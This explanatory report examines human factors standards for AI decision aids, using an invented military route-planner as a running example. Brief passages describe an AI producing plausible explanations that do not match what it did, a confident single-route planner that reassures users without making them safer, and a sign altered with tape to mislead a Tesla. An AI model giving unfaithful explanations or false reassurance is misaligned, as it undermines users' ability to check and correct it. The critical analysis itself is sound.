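International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standards apply to a much wider range of work. ISO 6385, *Ergonomics principles in the design of work systems* (2016), covers any setting in which people and equipment produce something together. Designers start from the goals of the whole system, divide functions between people and technology, and then design tasks, jobs, equipment and surroundings to match. A good task makes sense as a whole, gives workers some discretion and feedback, and neither overloads nor underloads them. It should also let them use and develop their skills, which suits the logistician better than the US military's aim of minimising skill. But the principles are general, so an inspector would have difficulty failing a design on any one of them.

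ISO 10075 covers mental workload in three parts. Part 1 defines the terms. Mental stress is everything outside a person that affects them mentally, and mental strain is the effect on that person, given their condition at the time. A queue of twelve convoys is the same stress for two logisticians, but it may strain the one at the end of a night shift far more. Part 2 gives advice on designing work to avoid fatigue, monotony and loss of vigilance. Part 3 sets requirements, such as reliability and validity, for methods of measuring workload. None of the parts sets a maximum workload, so an evaluator applying the military rule on mental demands could use ISO 10075 to choose a defensible measure but would still have to choose the limit.

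ISO 11064 deals with control centres, so it is the ISO standard closest to NUREG-0700. Four of its seven parts cover physical matters: control suite arrangement, room layout, workstation dimensions and the environment. Part 5 covers displays and controls, and Part 7 covers evaluation. Part 1 sets out the design process, in which a project must analyse tasks, involve users, allow for human error and record the reasons for its decisions.

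The ISO 9241 series on interaction between people and systems has dozens of parts. Part 303 sets measurable requirements for electronic displays. Part 110 (2020) gives seven principles for interaction, including that a system should suit the user's task, make its state clear and leave the user in control. The principles come with recommendations rather than pass/fail criteria. Part 210 (2019) is a process standard for human-centred design, in which the team studies who will use the system and where, specifies what they need, produces a design, evaluates it and repeats the cycle. It contains "shall" requirements, so a contract can enforce it, much as the medical device industry enforces IEC 62366.

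Part 810, *Robotic, intelligent and autonomous systems* (2020), is the only document in the series devoted to AI and similar systems. It discusses the human factors problems that robots, self-driving vehicles and software agents create, and where new standards might help. ISO published it as a technical report, which informs readers but contains no requirements, so citing it in a contract would not commit a supplier to anything.

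The other ISO standards are voluntary unless a contract or regulation cites them, and organisations that use them may adopt only the physical ones. The Federal Aviation Administration's 2016 standard lists ISO documents on display screens and graphical symbols as applicable, but not ISO 6385, ISO 10075 or ISO 11064.

### How many rules bind, and how old they are

Of the 178 rules in the FAA's 2016 chapter, 137 use "should" and 41 use "shall". The Volpe draft has 80 "should" rules and 20 "shall" rules, and the binding rules are unevenly spread.

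| Subject in the 2021 draft | Rules | "Shall" |
|---|---|---|
| General design | 27 | 7 |
| Decision aids | 27 | 0 |
| Minimising human error | 22 | 4 |
| Modes | 11 | 2 |
| Monitoring | 6 | 1 |
| Degradation and failure | 7 | 6 |

None of the rules on decision aids is binding. Failure has the highest proportion of binding rules, and five of the six there require things such as sensors whose status a user can verify and faults that a technician can find without taking the equipment apart. A test engineer can check all of these on the bench. Similarly, "shall" is most common in MIL-STD-1472 where measurement is easiest.

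Automated functions "shall behave predictably" in the 2016 chapter, but only "should be predictable" in the draft. However, the draft requires an override for users who need to operate outside normal limits, which the 2016 chapter only recommended. The weaker wording on predictability may be the more honest choice, since neither version gives a way to test it.

Most of the draft's 27 rules on decision aids draw on older work than the dates on the covers suggest. Sixteen rest entirely on works published between 1985 and 2002, chiefly a 1998 US Army style guide for aviation software and books and reports on cockpit automation. Ten more cite the 2020 edition of NUREG-0700, but the FAA printed those rules in nearly the same words in 2003 and credited the 1996 edition. Only the rule on rationale has clearly changed in content since then. The one remaining rule, which is based on newer research,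 recommends that an aid offer a recommendation if the aid is at least 70% reliable.

The guidance's assumption about software is a more serious problem than its age. People's memory and attention have not changed since 1996, and the advice to reveal uncertainty is still good. But a decision aid of the 1990s typically followed rules written by an engineer, and the 2016 chapter recommends that an aid be able to draw its "rules network" for the user. A planner that learned to choose routes from thousands of past convoys may have no such network. Its developer could have it produce a plausible explanation instead, and the chapter has no test of whether an explanation matches what the software did.

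### Three rules and the bridge

Suppose the office buying the route planner copies three of these recommendations into its contract and changes each "should" to "shall".

The draft's rule on rationale requires the planner to explain each route. A lenient evaluator would accept "lowest fuel use," but that wouldn't help the logistician, who already knows that an engineer has condemned the bridge. The rule's own example sets a higher standard because it includes the information behind the recommendation. A developer who followed it would show the bridge's load rating next to the route, and the logistician would have a good chance of connecting the rating with the phone call. Following that example, the buyer should list in the requirement the facts that every rationale must include.

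The rule on incomplete, missing, unreliable or invalid data appears in both versions of the chapter. The planner's load rating is present and in the right format, so software that checks only for blanks and errors would raise no flag. Whether the rating is "unreliable" depends on its age, but the rule contains nothing about age. If the buyer counted any bridge survey more than, say, 30 days old as unreliable, an evaluator could test the planner by loading old surveys. An engineer would have to choose the real limit. Even then, the flag would warn only that the rating might be wrong, and if most bridges had old surveys, the logistician would soon stop noticing it.

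The rule on equally prominent cues comes closest to addressing the problem. The planner's route is a bright line on the map, while the engineer's warning is a note on a pad beside the keyboard. To make them equally prominent, the developer would have to let the logistician enter the warning and then show it on the map at the bridge, as boldly as the route. The next logistician on shift would then see the warning too, which would solve a problem that MIL-STD-1472 leaves open. The rule dates from 2016, cites 1999 work by Mosier and Skitka, and is among those that the Volpe draft leaves out.

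## What the standards leave out for decision-making work with AI

An office buying the route planner could borrow the aviation rule on equally prominent cues only after someone noticed that the military standard has no similar rule. Checklists make such omissions hard to see because they include only rules that have already been written. A gap audit finds these omissions by examining the work first and then looking for rules that cover it.

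### How to audit a standard for gaps

The auditor begins by listing what the person and the software must do together. Each item should be an action that an observer could see happen or fail to happen, such as "the logistician refuses a route." Terms like "trust" and "map usability" are too vague to match with a rule. The list should include days when someone has to correct the planner as well as routine ones, since those corrections are the main reason for an audit.

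*MIL-STD-46855A*, the US military's process standard, has a good list of what the developer must identify for each critical task: the information the operator needs, the information the operator has, how the operator evaluates the decision, which decisions are possible, what actions could follow and how much time there is. Comparing the first two items immediately reveals the bridge problem, because the logistician needs the bridge's present load limit but the screen shows the limit from the last survey.

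The auditor then looks for the closest rule in every document the buyer could cite: MIL-STD-1472, MIL-STD-46855A, the FAA's 2016 automation chapter and the nuclear regulator's NUREG-0700. In the table below, an item is "covered" if a published standard has a binding rule that an evaluator could use to reject the planner or the analysis behind it. It is "advice" if the closest rule is a recommendation, or is binding but too vague to check. The table omits the Volpe Center's draft, which apparently has not been adopted.

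| What the logistician must be able to do | Closest existing rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Read the proposed route and fuel load | MIL-STD-1472: character height, clear units | Covered |
| See which mode the planner is in | MIL-STD-1472: must show "special" modes | Covered |
| Refuse a route | FAA: override where lives depend on the control | Covered |
| Learn that the planner has failed | FAA: automation must report its failures | Covered |
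| Have time to check a route before the trucks leave | *MIL-STD-46855A*: developer must compare time needed with time available | Covered |
| See why the planner chose the route | FAA and NUREG-0700: show the rationale | Advice |
| See that the bridge data are old | FAA: flag unreliable data | Advice |
| Foresee how the planner will react to a closed road | FAA: "shall behave predictably", with no measure | Advice |
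| Keep checking after months of good routes | FAA: train users to recognise automation bias | Advice |
| Tell the planner what the engineer said | None | Absent |
| Find out that an update has changed how the planner chooses | None; rules on mode changes come closest | Absent |
| Plan better convoys with the planner than without it | None; MIL-STD-1472 requires only that the work be no slower | Absent |

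Another auditor could dispute several of these verdicts. The item on time to check a route counts as covered only because the developer must do the analysis, and a poor analysis might still pass. Two of the five covered items depend on an aviation standard, which is part of a military contract only if the buyer cites it.

The standards mostly cover what the software shows or does at one moment. The missing items concern changes over time, the quality of the joint result, and information the person gives the machine. Work on some of these has started outside the standards. MITRE (2018), a non-profit that does research for the US government, lists specifying constraints for collaborative problem-solving among its teaming requirements, and HFES's *Proposed Standard* (2025) would cover how to test AI together with its users.

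In *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), Kirwan compared existing human factors requirements with those that AI assistants in cockpits and control towers would need. He found that most existing assurance methods were not made for AI that works as a teammate, and wrote 165 requirements in eight areas to fill the gap. Design teams applied these to three prototypes and found the requirements acceptable and useful. The prototypes are at an early stage, so nobody can yet tell whether the extra requirements make a finished system safer.

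### A critique of the medical standards

Lorenzo Strigini and Marwa Gadala, of City, University of London, came to this subject through a project to let a monitor of blood pressure and muscle response control an infusion pump by itself. They had to explore what could go wrong when control passed from a clinician to a machine. *Human Factors Standards and the Hard Human Factor Problems* (2020) reports what they found when they read the standards that apply to such devices in Europe.

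Those standards come from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). IEC 62366 sets out a usability engineering process for medical devices, with a companion volume of guidance. IEC 60601 covers the safety of medical electrical equipment, with separate parts on usability and alarms. Strigini and Gadala compared the text of the standards with research on how people use automated devices. Their paper is good evidence of how the text could mislead a designer, but not of how often it does, because they did not observe designers using the standards.

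One complaint about the standards is that they present usability as something a designer can improve in every respect at once. Under the alarm standard, designers should "minimize the number of false negative and false positive alarm conditions." A false negative is a danger the alarm misses, and a false positive is an alarm when there is no danger. Better detection can reduce both, but moving only the alarm's threshold reduces one and increases the other.

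The route planner shows why this matters (figures are illustrative). Suppose its routes cross 1,000 bridges in a month, 10 of them unsafe. At a sensitive setting, it warns about 9 of the 10 and also about 200 sound bridges. At a stricter setting, it warns about 6 of the 10 and about 40 sound ones. Only one warning in 23 is correct at the sensitive setting, compared with about one in 8 at the stricter one. If logisticians come to act on 40% of warnings at the sensitive setting and 90% at the stricter one, they will stop convoys at an average of 3.6 unsafe bridges with the sensitive setting and 5.4 with the stricter one, even though the stricter setting detects fewer.

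If logisticians acted on 70% of the sensitive setting's warnings, they would catch 6.3 unsafe bridges, and that setting would be the better choice. The designer therefore cannot choose the threshold from the software's accuracy alone, and has to measure how people respond. According to Strigini and Gadala, the best threshold may also vary between users, which is a reason to let users adjust it within limits. They found a more balanced discussion of false alarms in HE75, an American standard for medical devices.

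Security creates similar conflicts, and the reviewed IEC standards did not cover it. A login protects an infusion pump from tampering but delays a nurse in an emergency. Strict password rules lead people to share passwords or stick them on the equipment, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has reversed some of its password advice as a result. The IEC guidance does discuss other trade-offs well. For example, it warns that speeding up urgent treatment can introduce hazards if the design drops a critical confirmation step. A buyer of the planner could apply the same warning to the US military rule that lets a user accept a default with one keystroke.

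### The ignored battery warning

The IEC guidance lists examples of use errors next to interface faults that might have caused them. In one, a user ignores a warning symbol and lets a portable medical device run out of battery. The guidance attributes this to a symbol that was not noticeable enough, so the obvious remedy is to make the warning brighter or louder.

Strigini and Gadala point out that the user may have noticed the symbol and ignored it because experience had taught them that it seldom mattered, which is known as the "cry wolf" effect. A more insistent signal doesn't address that cause and may make it worse, since it interrupts people just as often for no good reason and annoys them more. They propose timing warnings close enough to the danger to be worth acting on but early enough to leave time to act, grouping and prioritising competing alarms, and covering the effect in training.

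The example is a hypothetical from a guidance document, so nobody can know what this user was thinking. A manufacturer with a real device could ask the people who let the battery run down whether they had seen the symbol, and check the device's log for how many times the symbol had appeared before without consequence.

The other examples they examine are mixed. In one, a clinician misses a dangerous rise in heart rate because the alarm limit is too high. The guidance blames a display that does not always show the limits, but a better display won't help if the clinician raised the limit on purpose to get fewer alarms, which is possible. In another, a user turns off a device without first disconnecting the patient's tube. Asking the user to confirm the disconnection would help whether the cause was a poor interface or a tired user, so concentrating on the interface does no harm in this case,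 and often won't in others.

The first problem is how the standards define their subject. They use "use error" instead of "user error" so that designers will stop blaming users, which is a worthwhile aim. But IEC 62366 also defines usability as a characteristic of the user interface, and its guidance presents better interface design as the main way to reduce harmful errors. A designer who takes this literally will look at the screen first and may never consider the algorithm's accuracy, the number of other alarms in the room or the time pressure on the ward. MIL-STD-1472 has a similar bias, since a planning system could satisfy its rules on highlighting with large, bright warnings that are nearly always wrong.

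### Definitions with blind spots

Some of the definitions also cause problems. In the IEC alarm standard, an "alarm condition" exists when the alarm system has detected a hazard. Taken literally, this definition excludes hazards that the system misses, although a note to it mentions missed alarm conditions. Strigini and Gadala worry that the definition draws attention away from silent failures, such as a device that drops into a fallback mode without a clear alert. They accept that an experienced designer in a safety-minded company would probably not be misled.

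The definition of "abnormal use" matters more because manufacturers must assess and reduce the risks of normal use but need only identify the risks of abnormal use. Use is abnormal if the user deliberately departs from normal use in a way that no further reasonable interface measure could control. The standard suggests interviewing users after a test to learn whether they understood the correct use and consciously acted against it.

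A nurse who widens an alarm's limits because constant false alarms are distracting has made a conscious choice, possibly for the patient's sake. The manufacturer could classify this as abnormal use and leave the risk unaddressed, even though the device's false alarms led to the choice. The second half of the definition of abnormal use should prevent this, because lowering the false alarm rate is a reasonable measure, though it may not count as an interface measure.

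A contract for the planner could have the same problem. Suppose logisticians switch off the old-survey flag because it appears on nearly every bridge. If the contract requires the developer to deal only with errors in "normal use", the developer can call switching off the flag misuse. The buyer could prevent this by stating in the contract that using any setting the software offers counts as normal use.

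### Automation bias and adaptation

In automation bias, people act on a machine's output, or lack of output, instead of checking. This is close to what researchers call "complacency", in which people stop monitoring because they have in effect handed the job to the machine. Strigini and Gadala cite a 2014 review by Goddard and colleagues, which suggested that such problems affected as many as 6 to 11% of users' decisions with medical devices.

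People rely on accurate machines partly out of carelessness, but also because they adapt to their tools, and relying on an accurate one saves time for other work. A clinician with a very reliable alarm may come to depend on it completely and miss a danger it does not detect, even one they would have caught before they had the alarm. Studies of computer-aided detection in breast screening, in which software marks suspicious areas on an X-ray, suggest a similar effect. Such tools can reduce total errors while shifting some of the risk from one kind of patient to another.

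Trust also changes with experience. A radiologist may start out sceptical of the detection software, see it mark tumours that are hard to find, and come to trust it more than it deserves. A single error can then destroy that trust, which can be hard to regain. If the software often marks one area falsely, the radiologist may dismiss a true mark there.

Telling people how reliable the machine is, as the IEC alarm standard recommends, can backfire through "probability matching", in which people agree with a machine about as often as it is right. Suppose the planner is right about whether a road is passable 80% of the time (an illustrative figure), and the logistician cannot tell when it is wrong. Someone who always agrees will be right 80% of the time. Someone who agrees with a random 80% of the judgements and reverses the rest will be right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68).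 Strigini and Gadala add that a good explanation can make wrong advice more convincing, so the FAA's rules on rationale may not be enough to solve the problem.

Existing rules deal with adaptation mainly through training. The FAA's 2016 chapter calls complacency "a major concern with automation", but it has much less on changing the machine to reduce complacency than on training. *MIL-STD-46855A* requires developers to consider how sustained and continuous operations affect human performance. That rule seems to be about long missions and fatigue, so a developer could satisfy it without considering how a well-rested logistician's habits change over six months.

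Tests seldom reveal these changes either, because participants often use an unfamiliar product once and know that someone is watching. Strigini and Gadala recommend evaluating devices and their logs after release. For the planner, that would mean recording how long logisticians look at each route and how often they change one, then comparing their first month with their sixth. Checking time could also fall because people get faster with practice, so the buyer would need to know whether they still catch bad routes.

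### Standards written for tools

In its introduction, CEN's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2022), the European edition of ISO's technical report on robotic, intelligent and autonomous systems, criticizes the series it belongs to for having so far treated the machine as a tool. A tool does what its user makes it do, so its designer has to make it visible, responsive and easy to handle. Software that pursues its own goal within a task raises questions that people normally ask about colleagues, such as what it is trying to do, whether it and its user have misunderstood each other, and what to fall back on if they have.

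The introduction goes rather far in places, for example when it suggests that interaction with such systems can become a relationship and their interface a personality. A military buyer may reasonably want the planner to remain a tool, so that there is no doubt about who is responsible.

The criticism also applies less to aviation than to the ISO series. In 2003 the FAA was already recommending that an automated system keep its user informed of its "operating mode, intent, function, and output." The inclusion of intent suggests that the FAA saw such systems as more than simple tools. The European aviation regulator goes further and grades AI by how it shares work with people, from support and advice to systems that nobody can override. Kirwan reports an argument that AI is only another form of automation until it reaches the grade at which it takes the initiative and negotiates with its human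 colleagues. By that test, a planner that only proposes routes is still a tool, and most of the older rules fit it. Those rules would fit much less well if the planner began to reorder the logistician's priorities or bargain with the planners of other units.

### Responsible, but without time to act

In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat behind the wheel. In *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications* (2023), Missy Cummings, a human factors professor at George Mason University, writes that two design decisions directly led to the death, although the driver's inattention clearly contributed too. The designers chose not to alert the driver when the vision software had trouble identifying a possible threat, and they did not equip the car to detect that the driver was distracted.

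She calls the problem a latent functionality gap. Engineers overestimate what the AI can do, so they do not plan for the moments when a person has to take over, and the person then lacks the time or the means to do so. *Shaping the development and use of Artificial Intelligence* (Grote, 2023) describes the legal and moral side of the same problem. Grote argues that people should answer only for what they can control, and that control requires some ability to understand, predict and influence the machine. In practice, accountability often falls on the individual user, who may understand the system least.

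The US military already has a rule that bears on this. *MIL-STD-46855A* requires the developer to compare how long tasks take with how long people have, and to consider which tasks come at the same time. Suppose the planner dispatches a convoy after five minutes unless the logistician vetoes it, and that checking a route takes three minutes. One convoy is manageable. If twelve proposals arrive together, the logistician has 36 minutes of checking to do in five, and an honest analysis would show this before anyone built the software. (The times are illustrative.)

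However, the analysis can only include tasks that someone has thought of, and people most urgently need to take over from AI when it does something its makers did not foresee. The rule that automation must leave the user in command can even make things worse. A developer could cite the logistician's veto as proof of compliance, and an inquiry could later cite the same veto as proof that the logistician was to blame. None of the rules in the audit requires that people have had enough time to use a veto before they are held responsible for not using it.

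### AI that changes, and failures that nobody listed

Software that learns from data can become less accurate without being changed, because the world comes to differ from the examples it was trained on. Engineers call this concept drift. Cummings gives the example of a system trained on old images that labels a building as a weapons facility when it is now a school. A planning system trained on summer convoys might do badly in its first winter.

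Developers also update their software constantly, and a change that looks small can have unexpected effects. Cummings calls for routine tests with people after any meaningful change, but admits that nobody has worked out which changes are meaningful. The FAA's rule on testing with representative users applies before new automation enters service, so a buyer who wants another test after an update has to write that into the contract.

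Some developers let an algorithm keep learning while people use it. Grote discusses the proposal to "freeze" algorithms and update them only at intervals, so that regulators and users have reliable information about the version in use. She objects that constant learning may produce better decisions, which could save lives in acute medicine. That objection seems weaker for the planner, where a slightly worse route usually wastes some fuel and an unannounced change in behaviour could surprise a logistician. But a frozen planner stays the same while the roads change, so it remains exposed to drift until the next update.

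Rules on failure work best for faults that engineers can name in advance, such as a dead sensor or a lost data link. Where an aid's limits are known, a developer can also follow the FAA's advice to warn users of problems beyond its capability, for example by having a route planner refuse to plan routes outside the mapped area. But a learned system can also fail on a case that looks ordinary to the software, so it has no fault to report. Cummings mentions researchers who used a small piece of tape on a speed limit sign to make a Tesla aim for 85 miles an hour in a 35 zone.

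In 2023 she found little or no agreement in industry or government on how to test for such failures, which limits what a standard could require. A standard can still require protection that does not depend on knowing the cause. For instance, the planner could avoid sending every convoy over the same bridge, so that one wrong load rating would not stop all the supplies.

### What the standards' writers can reply

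Strigini and Gadala themselves make much of the case for the standards. They think it plausible that the medical standards have reduced risks to patients, and they cite a finding that most incident reports about medical devices trace mainly to use error. Simple rules against obvious faults are worth having because many engineers still regard usability as a matter of keeping customers happy, and a standard that requires them to display dose limits on a pump can prevent a fatal dose.

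The IEC standards also mention harder problems, such as fatigue, distraction and users' mistaken ideas of how a device works, but usually give designers no guidance on handling them. A draft amendment to the alarm standard, open for comment until January 2019, added terms such as "alarm fatigue" and "nuisance alarm signal". Strigini and Gadala welcomed the terms but also wanted examples and remedies.

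The strongest argument for these omissions is that there is no agreed remedy. Researchers disagree about how much to tell users about a machine's reliability, and the right answer probably depends on the user and the task. Tests that follow people for months are expensive and sometimes impossible. Standards also have to be short enough to use, and several already exceed 100 pages. In 1999, the Department of Defense gave a related reason for not expanding its software criteria, saying that preserving designers' flexibility outweighed the benefit of more rules.

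This reply works for some lines of the audit but not others. No general rule could keep every logistician checking routes after six months, because whether they do depends on how often the planner errs, how much other work they have and what happens to people who are slow. But a rule that users must be able to correct the information the software relies on would suit almost any decision aid, and a tester could check it in minutes. Context seems unlikely to explain why the standards omit it.

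### Rules that exist but go unused

A buyer who finds a gap needs to know whether a suitable rule already exists. For the three absent lines in the table, none does, and closing the gaps takes new requirements and sometimes new research. For most of the four advice lines, a suitable recommendation has existed for years, but it protects the logistician only if the buyer finds it, makes it specific and puts it in the contract.

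MITRE's *Quenching the Thirst for Human-Machine Teaming Guidance* attributes much of the problem to US military acquisition not systematically applying research on how people work with automation. It turns that research into general requirements for buyers to adapt.

Human factors knowledge goes unused for several reasons. Grote collects explanations from her own field, including that its methods are complicated and impractical, that its specialists resist accepting that firms put money first, and that they are seldom present when companies make strategic decisions. Designers adopt the field's advice on interfaces far more readily than its advice on dividing work between people and machines. Grote also notes that explainable AI researchers are reinventing ideas that human factors specialists developed decades ago, such as mental models and supervisory control.

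The Uber accident involved both kinds of gap. Fifteen years earlier, the FAA had recommended that automation inform its user when it fails or degrades, and a vision system that cannot identify what is in the road has arguably degraded. The recommendation was public but did not apply to car companies. The car's inability to detect a distracted driver is closer to a gap of content, since the older rules deal mainly with the information a machine gives its user and include little on what it should detect about them.

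## Analysing the decisions before writing requirements

A gap audit is only as good as its list of what people must do. Someone who has never planned a convoy can guess that a logistician must be able to read a route and refuse it, but only a logistician can explain what makes a route look wrong. Analysts therefore have to study the decisions before anyone writes requirements. The US military's process standard already requires developers to do part of that work.

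### What the process standard requires

*MIL-STD-46855A* requires the developer to identify the functions the system has to perform and decide whether to assign each to people, hardware, software or some combination. The developer then breaks every function that involves a person into tasks. The analysis must describe, with numbers where possible, how well a person has to perform each task, how much the objective depends on it and the conditions in which people will do it. If the tasks demand more than the intended users can do, the developer must identify the gap and a way to reduce it.

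*MIL-STD-46855A* lists 23 items for the closer analysis of critical tasks. Four concern body movements and workspace. Others cover tools, staffing, hazards, communications, feedback, the probability of error and the chance of recovering from one. The analysis must include degraded modes of operation, so the planner's developer would have to consider how the logistician works when the road data stop updating. A separate workload analysis estimates the visual, auditory, motor and cognitive demands of each task, which could show how much attention a logistician has left for the map during a phone call.

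Only one of the 23 items, "information processing and decision evaluation process", deals directly with how a person judges. For the route planner, an analyst could accurately write that the logistician compares the route with the map and accepts or rejects it. This would not help a designer much, because it leaves out what the logistician looks for and what would lead to a rejection.

The standard also requires designs to provide enough decision support to minimise decisions made under uncertainty, time stress or workload stress. A developer could appear to meet this requirement without helping anyone. For example, a planner that always returns one route with high confidence may make the logistician feel less uncertain without making the bridge any safer.

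Cognitive task analysis can supply the missing detail. Analysts use structured interviews and observation to find the cues, judgements and strategies behind skilled work. Under *MIL-STD-46855A*, developers have to do this analysis only "if required", so the buyer should require it in the contract. A companion handbook, MIL-HDBK-46855A, gives guidance on carrying out the human engineering work but does not bind the developer.

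### Retelling a hard case

The Critical Decision Method, which the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues introduced, is an interview about one difficult incident that the expert lived through. Dominguez, Bonaceto and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive Engineering Toolkit*, a MITRE guide for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, describe four passes through the incident:

1. The expert chooses a case that was out of the ordinary and tested their skill, and tells it briefly from beginning to end.
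2. The interviewer goes through it again with the expert and builds a timeline. It marks each point at which the expert's understanding changed, or at which the expert made a decision or took an important action.
3. At each of those points, the interviewer asks what information the expert had, which cues mattered and what the goals were at that moment.
4. The interviewer changes the facts, for example by asking what the expert would have done if the radio had failed.

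The method works because experts often remember unusual cases in detail. Analysts learn less from routine cases because people handle them almost automatically and have trouble explaining what they did. An interview takes 90 minutes to two hours or more, and analysts can split it into two sessions, finishing the timeline in the first.

Memory is also the method's main weakness. An expert who knows how the night ended may remember being more certain than they were, or may forget a warning that turned out not to matter. For convoys, an analyst can check the timeline against the radio log to see what the logistician could have known and when, though not what they were thinking.

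### The Knowledge Audit

A single incident may leave out much of a job. The Knowledge Audit covers more of it because the interviewer asks for a short example of each kind of expertise. It is one of three interviews that Militello and Hutton published in 1998 as Applied Cognitive Task Analysis.

The set starts with a task diagram. A practitioner divides the job into three to six steps, and the analyst circles those that need difficult thinking. In the Knowledge Audit, the analyst then asks roughly seven questions about the circled steps. The questions cover what experts notice that novices miss, how experts spot something unusual, including something that should have happened but didn't, how they anticipate what comes next, which tricks they use and when they improvise. For each example, the analyst also records why a novice would find the situation hard and which cues and strategies the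 expert used.

Two further questions are optional. One asks for a case in which the equipment would have fooled a less experienced person, because novices "usually believe whatever the equipment says". The other asks for the scenario the expert would use to teach someone humility. When an AI planner is about to be introduced into a job, the equipment question should be compulsory, and answers to the humility question could later supply test cases.

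In the third interview, the Simulation Interview, several people work through the same scenario and explain at each stage what they think is happening and what they would do. It suits an analyst who wants to compare people, because everyone faces the same facts.

### Asking what people must know about the automation

None of these interviews was designed specifically for automation. *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) adapts the Knowledge Audit for that purpose. Its 90-minute interview starts with half an hour of background. The analyst describes the planned system, then asks what the person's three to five main tasks are, which are the hardest mentally, and where existing automation falls short. The person also recounts one difficult case, in much less detail than the Critical Decision Method requires.

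The remaining hour covers working with the automation. The analyst wants to learn what the person must know about its goals, its progress, its likely errors and how it adapts when circumstances change. People find such questions hard to answer in the abstract, so the guide has concrete ones, such as when they were last confused about what their system was doing, in which conditions it gives unreliable information, and what they would not want a digital team member to do.

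The answers from Army planners show how useful this can be. One wanted to override the software's terrain analysis, because a dry creek bed on the route may be impassable after three days of rain. Another asked whether the travel times allowed for units driving cross-country instead of on roads. Like the logistician who has heard about the bridge, both planners were thinking of facts the software might not take into account.

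The guide sorts its questions under ten themes, such as whether people can predict what the automation will do and whether they can redirect it. Covering all ten in an hour would leave six minutes for each, so the interviewers choose the relevant ones beforehand, based on pilot interviews or discussions with developers and programme managers. McDermott and colleagues kept six for a mission-planning tool but prescribe no fixed number. Three to five themes would leave 12 to 20 minutes for each, which seems a more realistic time to hear a story and ask follow-up questions.

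Developers should not make this choice alone, because they may leave out the theme on which their product is weakest. Two pilot interviews with logisticians would take little effort and help guard against this. If there is only an hour in total, the guide advises shortening or dropping the questions about existing automation and the difficult case. For the planner, it would be better to drop a theme and keep the difficult case, because an analyst is most likely to hear about something like the bridge there.

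The guide also advises interviewers to reassure people that the automation will not replace them. Worried people say less, but an analyst may not know whether the reassurance is true and shouldn't give it on the buyer's behalf.

MITRE (2020) also adapted this kind of interview for an AI aid to wargaming, in which staff test a plan by playing out the enemy's responses. In each interview, one person asked the questions and two took notes. The questions covered, among other things, a time when wargaming had gone badly and a time when it had gone well.

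Fitzgerald, Morris and colleagues (2024), in *Building Trust in Human-Machine Teaming for Autonomous Space Sensing*, held hour-long interviews with users of MACHINA, an AI system that schedules the telescopes the US Space Force uses to track satellites. They drew 22 cognitive requirements from the interviews, meaning mental tasks that the people and the software must manage between them. Operators wanted to preview a schedule before it ran. They also wanted to set priorities themselves, because the software would have no information about political events or a change in the commander's intent. One operator said the existing system would mix up two objects if they swapped places while no telescope was observing them.

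These findings are specific enough for a developer to act on, but they come from few people. The paper reports eight interviewees in its text and seven in a table, and three of them were already testing the system for its developers. Only one worked on the worldwide telescope network, although McDermott and colleagues recommend at least three to five people for each role. Nobody has compared a version of MACHINA built on these findings with one built without them.

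### Three findings from one interview

In this invented example, an analyst uses the Critical Decision Method to interview a logistician with twelve years' experience. The logistician chooses to discuss a night of heavy flooding. The map showed a bridge as open, but a convoy due to report from the far side at 02:00 had not done so by 02:20. The logistician stopped the next convoy at the last junction before the bridge, phoned a depot across the river and learned that water had cut the road beyond the bridge. The second convoy took the long route and arrived almost out of fuel, because it had loaded fuel for the short one.

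The analyst draws three findings from this story.

A missing message can be the most important cue. The logistician began to doubt the road because a report did not arrive. No screen showed that it was missing, and an analyst who used the manuals to list the available information would probably have overlooked it. When the planner proposes a route, the logistician needs to see whether an earlier convoy on the same road is overdue.

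**Logisticians keep a second route open.** The logistician explains that loaded trucks cannot turn round on the approach to the bridge, so the junction was the last place to change the plan. A planner that proposes a single route, with just enough fuel for it, removes the option of switching. The logistician needs to know where the last turning point is and how much fuel the alternative route would take.

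**Planning by hand teaches people what to check.** In the fourth pass, the analyst asks what would have happened if an AI planner had produced the route. The logistician thinks the second convoy would probably have driven on to the bridge. The logistician knew about the junction only from drawing the route by hand that afternoon. Logisticians learn the roads by planning routes, so they will need another way to learn them once the AI planner takes over that work.

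One interview cannot show whether other logisticians work this way. The analyst could use the events of that night in a Simulation Interview, describing them in stages to four other logisticians and noting who asks about the overdue convoy. If none did, the first finding would still be worth using, but the software would have to point out the overdue convoy instead of relying on people to look for it.

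### Mapping the limits of the work

The analyst reached the third finding only by asking about a future with the planner in it. Most interviews are about current work. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023), an article in *Ergonomics*, argues that descriptions of current work are a poor basis for designing AI systems. They depend on which events analysts happened to observe and what equipment people happened to have. A new tool then changes the behaviour its designers studied, so the description goes out of date.

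The researchers also object to methods that divide the work between people and machines in advance, including the ten-level scale of automation. The scale focuses on one person, one machine and one task, with each function assigned to either the person or the machine. They cite a study of military transport scheduling in which the software's options were usually obsolete because circumstances had changed, including the commander's priorities. When people could adjust the software's parameters and add their own options, they considered a wider range of options than they might have alone.

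Their ambulance example shows what they think designers should aim for. Software gives a driver the fastest route. A dispatcher overhears a colleague mention a blocked road and suggests a detour, but on arriving the driver sees a way round the blockage across a golf course and takes it. The software then works out new directions from there. The researchers call this unplanned division of work self-organisation. A design that gave route planning entirely to the software might have prevented it.

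They propose cognitive work analysis, which maps the purposes and limits of the work instead of one expected sequence of steps. It consists of five analyses, shown here for the route planner:

| Analysis | What the analyst works out | For the route planner |
|---|---|---|
| Work domain | What the work is for, and the means and limits within which it takes place | Units need supplies on time, at acceptable risk to drivers, with the trucks, fuel, roads and bridges that exist |
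| Activity | What must happen in recurring situations, whoever does it | Before each convoy leaves, someone or something must establish that the bridges will hold |
| Strategies | The different ways of doing it | Read the last survey, phone an engineer, ask a driver who crossed today, send a light truck first |
| Social organisation and cooperation | Who could do it | The engineer, the drivers, the logistician, the planner |
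| Competencies | What each of them would need | Drivers need to recognise damage and have a quick way to report it |

This analysis includes bridge strength even if no interviewee has ever seen a bridge fail. It also suggests that drivers could report on bridges, which an analyst might not learn from interviewing logisticians who have always phoned the engineers.

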